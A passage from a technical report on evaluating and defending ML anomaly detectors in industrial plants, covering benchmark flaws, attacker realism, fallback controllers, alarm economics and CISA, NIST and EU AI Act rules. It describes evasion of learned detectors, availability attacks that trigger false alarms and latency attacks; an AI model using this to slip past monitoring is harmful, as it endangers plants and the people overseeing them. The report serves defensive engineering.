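|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 |
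| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| MERLIN | 0.934 | 0.217 |
| PCA error | 0.895 | 0.833 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 |

With point adjustment, random guessing beat all seven published detectors on SWaT and on both tested versions of WADI. MERLIN's ordinary F1 was no higher than 0.218, which is about what a detector would get by flagging every record.

One of the simplest detectors, based on principal component analysis (PCA), had the best ordinary F1 score. It rebuilds each set of readings from 30 main directions of variation and flags sets it rebuilds poorly. Sarfraz and colleagues also replaced several neural networks with linear models trained to copy them, and the ordinary F1 scores hardly changed. Years of rising adjusted scores may therefore reflect little real progress.

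*DARTs* (2025) still uses point adjustment for all its results. In *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the highest adjusted F1 among ten detectors on SWaT is 94.5%, lower than the 96.3% that Sarfraz and colleagues got from guessing. This comparison is rough because the two studies may use differently prepared data.

Debicha, Jia and their colleagues scored individual records, so point adjustment doesn't affect their results. It matters more for defences that use reconstruction or prediction, because much of the evidence for them comes from tests of anomaly detectors.

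Garg and colleagues propose a score that combines the precision for single records with the share of attacks that the detector flagged at least once. In the series above, the precision is one-third and the detector flagged the only attack, so the score is 0.50. Other scores give credit for an attack only if the detector flags a minimum share of it, or flags it within its first few steps. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes both.

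Newer measures aren't necessarily more reliable, though. *RoCA* (2025) reports that random scores also do well on affiliation metrics, a popular alternative. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared more than 20 measures and found that they differ by up to a factor of ten in how well they separate real detectors from guessing. The easiest safeguard is to include a random detector in every table of results.

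### Faults in the standard datasets

The papers that Lamberts and colleagues reviewed used 1.3 datasets on average, so a fault in one dataset can determine a paper's whole result.

A single attack dominates the scores on SWaT because it lasted about ten hours and accounts for nearly two-thirds of the attacked seconds in the full recording. Garg and colleagues evidently left it out, since the longest attack in their version lasts 28 minutes. They used 414,569 seconds of the attack recording, of which 4.65%, or about 19,300 seconds, were under attack. Sarfraz and colleagues used about 449,900 seconds, apparently with one record for every ten seconds, and reported that 12.2%, or about 54,900 seconds, were under attack.

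Six of the seven published detectors that Sarfraz and colleagues tested on the SWaT dataset had an ordinary F1 between 0.765 and 0.810. A detector that flagged the dataset's ten-hour attack from start to finish and missed all the others would score about 0.79. The published detectors' scores may therefore depend largely on that one attack.

SWaT's labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. Lamberts and colleagues cite a report that an attack's effects may appear late and continue after the attack has ended. For instance, the plant took nearly two hours to settle after the 12-minute attack on the first tank. If a detector flags the disturbed readings during those two hours, thousands of them may count as false positives even though the plant is still recovering.

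A more important problem for a defending model is that the attacks in SWaT and WADI mostly show up as unusual behaviour of individual sensors, as Garg and colleagues found. They found no public dataset known to contain attacks in which every sensor looks normal by itself and only the relations between sensors are wrong. The best detector in their study used a separate autoencoder for each sensor, so it couldn't check relations between sensors. A high score on SWaT or WADI is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch carefully forged sensor readings.

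Sarfraz and colleagues want researchers to stop using SWaT as a benchmark, though they cite other researchers for the reasons. It would be sensible to stop using it to rank anomaly detectors by F1. Its recording of normal operation is still useful for testing a defending model, because researchers can alter the readings themselves and know exactly which ones they changed.

Scores on WADI are hard to compare because papers use different versions of it. GDN's ordinary F1 was 0.347 on a version with 127 sensors and 0.571 on one with 112. The versions also differ in the number of attacked records, 1,633 and 918 respectively out of 17,280, so the sensors may not be the only reason for the gap. Someone who compared the two scores without checking the versions would mistake the difference for a large improvement in detection.

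The network datasets have other weaknesses. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset, so its traffic poorly matches that of a modern plant. Alhajjar and colleagues list further limits, including how its creators generated the traffic, the proportion of attacks, and the dataset's size.

CIC-IDS2017 probably has some of the same errors as its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which came from the same institute and a similar process. elShehaby and Matrawy used a corrected edition of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 because the original contained wrongly computed features and wrong labels. Wrong intrusion labels matter less than wrong features to a defending model that only has to recognise alterations, since the researchers make the alterations themselves. If the features are wrong, the model may learn patterns that wouldn't exist in correctly processed traffic.

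### Are the simulated attackers too strong?

Many tests give the attacker complete knowledge of the protected model. elShehaby and Matrawy call this highly unrealistic for a working intrusion detector, because outsiders can neither inspect it nor send it queries. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view. If this is right, these tests understate how well a defence would work against most real attackers.

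*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no real incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse.

They also argue that researchers poorly measure the effort and money an attack takes. Studies usually count the queries an attacker sends to the model. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks against learned models at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

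Attacks on plants have often been simple as well. Malikussaid and Sutiyo describe a 2023 campaign against American water utilities in which the attackers reached internet-exposed controllers, often through default passwords. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the intruders took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers. Neither group had to deceive a learned model. For an operator that still uses default passwords, changing them is more urgent than buying a defending model.

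This evidence has limits. Apruzzese and colleagues write that they "cannot prove it (yet)", and their search dates from 2022. An attack that deceives a detector may also never reach a public database. Insiders also threaten plants. In 2000, a former employee used his knowledge of a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, to release about a million litres of raw sewage.

The published detection rates can't be assumed to hold for weaker attackers either, because a model trained on gradient-based changes may miss crude forgeries. Apruzzese and colleagues are right that a defence against attackers with limited knowledge has value, since such attackers are more common. But a test of that defence should include the methods those attackers would choose, such as replaying old readings or freezing a sensor, as well as gradient attacks by someone who doesn't know about the defence.

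### What a credible test reports

Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, find that research on intrusion detectors deals only partly with adaptive attacks, and they recommend testing against them. For a defending model in a plant, a credible test would report:

- **Attacker knowledge.** What the attacker knows about both models, and which sensors, commands or traffic features the attacker can change.
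- **Unseen attacks.** The detection rate for attack methods that were missing from the training data, and for weaker versions of familiar ones.
- **An adaptive attack.** How often an attacker who knows about the defence gets past it, and how much larger the alteration has to be.
- **False alarms per day.** A count from continuous normal operation, including start-ups and maintenance. Even if there are none in seven days, the true rate could be as high as about three a week.
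- **Detection delay.** The time from the first altered reading to the alarm, including the time the model needs to compute its verdict.
- **Physical damage avoided.** How far the water rises, or how fast the car hits the obstacle, with and without the defence. This requires a testbed or simulator that reacts to the false readings.

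## What should the plant do when the alarm sounds?

When a defending model on an office network flags a packet, a firewall can drop it and the sender will usually try again, but a plant controller can't wait for a retry. According to Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues, a PLC in SWaT runs its program every 500 ms, and after each run the valve is either open or shut, regardless of the defending model's output.

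Olowononi and colleagues observed in 2021 that few researchers had asked what a system should do once it is under attack. Most of the tests described so far don't address this either, since they measured only whether and when the alarm went off.

### Four ways to keep going

A single tank is enough to compare the possible responses. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues give flows of 2.5 m³ an hour into SWaT's first tank and 1.8 m³ an hour out. If we assume a floor area of 1 m², the level rises by 700 mm an hour when the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is running. The level normally stays between 500 and 800 mm and must not exceed 1,100 mm.

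The simplest response is to hold the last command. If the valve was open, it stays open, and one PLC cycle adds only 0.1 mm of water. This works for a brief alarm, but in a long attack, holding the valve open for an hour would overfill the tank. The last command may also be wrong already, because many detectors need several readings before they raise an alarm. Returning to the command from before the suspicious readings began is safer.

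The plant can instead replace the suspect reading with an estimate. A program takes the last trusted level, adds the measured inflow and subtracts the measured outflow. Production continues, but errors build up. If the inlet meter is wrong by 2%, the estimate drifts by 50 mm an hour and uses up a 300 mm margin in six hours. The estimate also fails if the attacker has forged the flow readings or had already falsified the starting level.

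Going to a safe state means putting the equipment where it can do no harm. For the tank, this means closing the inlet valve and stopping the pump, which halts all output. If the valve closes but the pump keeps running, the level falls from 800 mm to 250 mm in about 18 minutes, and the pump may soon run dry. Some systems have no good safe state, such as a car in the fast lane of a motorway or the only water supply to a hospital.

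Finally, the alarm can call an operator, who can look into the tank. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners in six other countries, recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. It also warns that people who rely heavily on automation lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An operator who has not run the tank by hand for three years is less able to take over than the emergency plan assumes.

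### A simple controller in reserve

A fifth response is to hand the valve to another controller. In the Simplex arrangement, a complicated controller runs the plant most of the time, and a simple one stands by. Engineers have verified that the simple controller keeps the plant within its limits when it takes over from any state in a known region. A switch transfers control to the simple controller before the plant leaves that region.

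For the tank, the complicated controller might be a learned model that saves electricity by choosing when to fill. The simple one closes the valve when the level is too high. Suppose the valve takes 10 seconds to close and the PLC may need one more cycle to react. With the pump stopped, the level rises by about 0.7 mm a second, so it can rise another 7 mm after the handover. The simple controller must therefore take over before the level passes about 1,092 mm, and a sensible engineer would set the threshold much lower.

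The switch responds to the state of the plant, so it doesn't depend on detecting an attack on the learned model. If the defending model misses an adversarial example and the learned controller leaves the valve open, the simple controller still takes over at the set level. The tank's safety therefore no longer depends on the defending model, though that model can trigger the switch earlier.

Switching to a simple, verified controller works well against small alterations to sensor readings. A 4 mm shift in the level reading might flip a learned controller's decision, but it only makes the simple controller close the valve 4 mm past the intended level. Switching doesn't protect against large forgeries. If the reported level is 400 mm too low, the switch and the simple controller both act on the false number. The verified controller therefore needs a trustworthy sensor, ideally one that the learned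 controller's network can't reach.

The fallback in DODEM, the engine-maintenance defence, is different because it is a second learned model, which nobody has verified.

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues describe two related safeguards for controllers that learn by trial and error. One is a shield that checks each action against a formal specification, and the other checks during operation that a recovery policy is still available. They note that both require a known model of how the system moves from one state to the next. A plant's engineers may not have such a model.

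BALLAST's shield is the learned plant model that blocks dangerous network changes. Its developers counted a safety violation whenever a monitored value was out of range in two successive one-second readings. BALLAST had none in 50 simulated runs, while RL-MTD, an earlier learned defence of the same general kind, had five. Zero in 50 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8% per run. A learned shield also lacks the main advantage of Simplex, in which the component with final control is simple enough to verify.

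### How late can the alarm be?

Let M be the distance between the level when the attack begins and the level that must not be exceeded, v the speed at which the water rises, and s the time from the alarm until the response takes effect. The longest detection delay the plant can afford is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{M}{v} - s$$

In the worst case, the attack begins at 800 mm, where the valve should have closed, leaving a margin of 300 mm. With the pump running, the water takes 1,543 seconds, or nearly 26 minutes, to rise that far. If the attacker also stops the pump, it takes 432 seconds.

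Suppose again that the valve takes 10 seconds to close, that checking a second sensor takes a minute, and that an operator needs five minutes to respond:

| Response to the alarm | Time needed after the alarm | Longest detection delay, pump running | Longest detection delay, pump stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve automatically | 10 s | 1,533 s | 422 s |
| Check a second sensor, then close it | 70 s | 1,473 s | 362 s |
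| Wait for an operator to close it | 310 s | 1,233 s | 122 s |

The retrained detectors in Malikussaid and Sutiyo's simulated chemical plant took 210 seconds to report a stealthy attack. At this tank, a delay that long would be acceptable with either automatic response, but with the pump stopped it would be too long for the operator.

The margin may also be smaller, because an attacker who has already shifted the level reading by 100 mm without setting off the alarm can begin the attack at a true level of 900 mm. With the pump stopped, that leaves 288 seconds, which is less than the operator needs even if the detector reacts instantly.

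A water tank usually leaves time to respond to an alarm. In a car at motorway speed, there is no time to call an operator, and checking a second sensor has to take milliseconds. The same formula applies to the car, but it rules out most of the responses.

The defending model's computing time is part of d and varies widely between published designs. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues allow their plant model 50 ms for a forecast. MANDA, in the 2026 test by Kumar and colleagues, needed 1.5 seconds per record, which is three PLC cycles. Engineers have to decide what the controller does when the verdict is late. An attacker who slows the defence down can get past it if the controller accepts inputs by default, or stop the plant if the controller rejects them by default. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST vocabulary of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list such energy-latency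 attacks and note that the attacker only needs to be able to send inputs to the model.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker who wants to stop production may not need to deceive the protected model. If the plant shuts down whenever the defending model rejects its inputs, a few obviously altered readings are enough. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "availability attack" for deliberate interference that keeps people from using a system. The strongest noise in Jia and colleagues' tests on SWaT had this kind of effect.

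If each shutdown lasted two hours, about as long as SWaT took to settle after the attack on its first tank, an attacker could keep a plant off permanently by triggering 12 well-timed alarms a day. The attacker would succeed even though the defending model correctly detected altered data each time.

A more patient attacker could set off the alarm repeatedly so that the staff stop trusting it. After several unexplained stops, operators may raise the threshold, switch to manual control or ignore the alarm, and the attacker can then launch the serious attack. CISA warns that alarm errors cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and may lead to further human error. Ordinary false positives have the same effect without any attacker.

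A defence can disturb the plant even if it never stops it. The five violations under RL-MTD, for example, happened because the defence moved network addresses at the wrong moments. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues argue that a defence that ignores the timing of industrial networks can disrupt operations more severely than the attack it is meant to prevent.

### Matching the response to the evidence

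An alarm doesn't have to trigger the most drastic response. Let p be the probability that an alarm marks a real attack, L the loss that the response would prevent, and C the cost of the response itself. Responding is worthwhile on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose an overflow would cost $500,000. Calling an operator costs $50, switching to the simple controller costs $500, and stopping the plant costs $5,000. These responses then make sense when the probability of an overflow is above 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, respectively.

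Suppose the defending model raises one false alarm a week and the plant suffers one real attack in ten years, which the model detects. Then about one alarm in 521 responds to a real attack, so p is about 0.19%. The alarm justifies calling the operator and switching controllers, but not shutting down the plant.

A second source of evidence can change this. Suppose an independent level switch confirms one false alarm in 1,000 and 90% of real attacks. Over ten years, the plant could expect 0.52 confirmed false alarms and 0.9 confirmed attacks. If the switch confirmed an alarm, there would be a 63% chance that the attack was real, which is easily enough to justify stopping the plant.

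These figures assume that attackers don't adapt, and confirmation also helps an attacker who wants to stay hidden:

| The plant stops if | To hide an attack, the attacker must deceive | To force a needless stop, the attacker must deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Either source raises an alarm | Both sources | Either source |
| Both sources raise an alarm | Either source | Both sources |

No single rule protects against both false alarms and missed attacks, but different responses can follow different rules. If only the defending model reports something suspicious, the plant could call the operator and switch to the simple controller, since both steps cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. A shutdown could require confirmation, except that a float switch at the rim of the tank should be able to close the valve by itself. An attacker would then gain very little by deceiving the defending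 model into either kind of error.

The second source has to operate separately from the defending model. Vassilev and colleagues report that combining several kinds of data in one model doesn't necessarily make it more robust, and that altering only one kind can be enough to deceive it. Feeding the float switch's signal into the defending model as another input would therefore be a poor substitute for wiring the switch to the valve.

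Engineers can also reduce needless stops by raising the defending model's alarm threshold or, if it uses a CUSUM test, the test's slack, but either change lets a hidden attacker do more without setting off the alarm.

Limiting the number of automatic shutdowns is risky. If the plant allows three a day and ignores further alarms, an attacker can provoke three and then begin the real attack. It is safer to limit how soon the plant returns to the learned controller. After a handover, the simple controller could keep control of the valve for at least ten minutes, and after the third handover in a day, until someone has inspected the sensors. An attacker could still use false alarms to keep the plant on the simple controller, but the loss would be limited to the extra expense of running it, such as 2% more electricity. A plant whose fallback is cheaper to run can therefore respond more freely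 to doubtful alarms.

### What CISA and NIST recommend

CISA's December 2025 guidance covers machine learning in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It recommends failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for triggering them. It also recommends that emergency plans cover attacks on the AI system and explain how to bypass or replace it. The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for detection delay or switching time, which depend on the plant.

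It also recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where a model does change the control logic, safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors should create points at which a person can intervene. CISA acknowledges that problems can escalate before operators notice them. As the tank shows, that may leave little time to act, so the plant should have an automatic fallback as well as human intervention.

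CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outside systems lasting access to that network. Under such a design, a defending model in a company's cloud could receive readings and telephone an operator, but it couldn't switch controllers. The model would have to run inside the plant to make the handover automatically.

CISA suggests that as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection. This part of the advice looks doubtful because attackers have repeatedly fooled anomaly detectors, whereas a fixed limit on an independent sensor gives them no adversarial input to compute. Anomaly detection may find subtler faults, but it would be safer to add it to the fixed limit than to replace the limit with it.

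NIST's document defines terms and surveys the field, and following it is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues want defenders to be able to recognise that a model is under attack so they can act before it does something harmful, but they describe this as an ongoing challenge. Citing Tramèr, they call detecting adversarial examples "equivalent to robust classification", which is slightly stronger than what he proved. They are still right to conclude that organisations that entrust important decisions to a model may need safeguards beyond testing it against attacks.

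### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their technical solutions must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks", including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples.

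So detection alone may not satisfy the law, although the phrase "where appropriate" is open to interpretation. Backup or fail-safe plans are optional, mentioned as one possible way to achieve robustness. Suppliers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum delay. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

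These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

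It is less clear whether the defending model would count as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the category covers safety components. The Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, in a passage reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. In its examples from electricity grids, the European Commission excludes a system that monitors network traffic purely for cybersecurity but includes one that looks for anomalies in operating data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown.

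A defending model could resemble either example. If it only reports altered traffic to a security team, it probably falls outside the high-risk category. If it can take control of the valve from a safety controller, it may fall inside. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines also cover systems that supervise another system performing a safety function. Either way, if the protected model is high-risk, its supplier would still need measures against attacks on it, and the defending model might be one of them.

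EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, under the Omnibus, the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, which will instead follow rules specific to the sector. The same learned controller could therefore be subject to different legal requirements in a water utility's pumping station and in a packaging machine.
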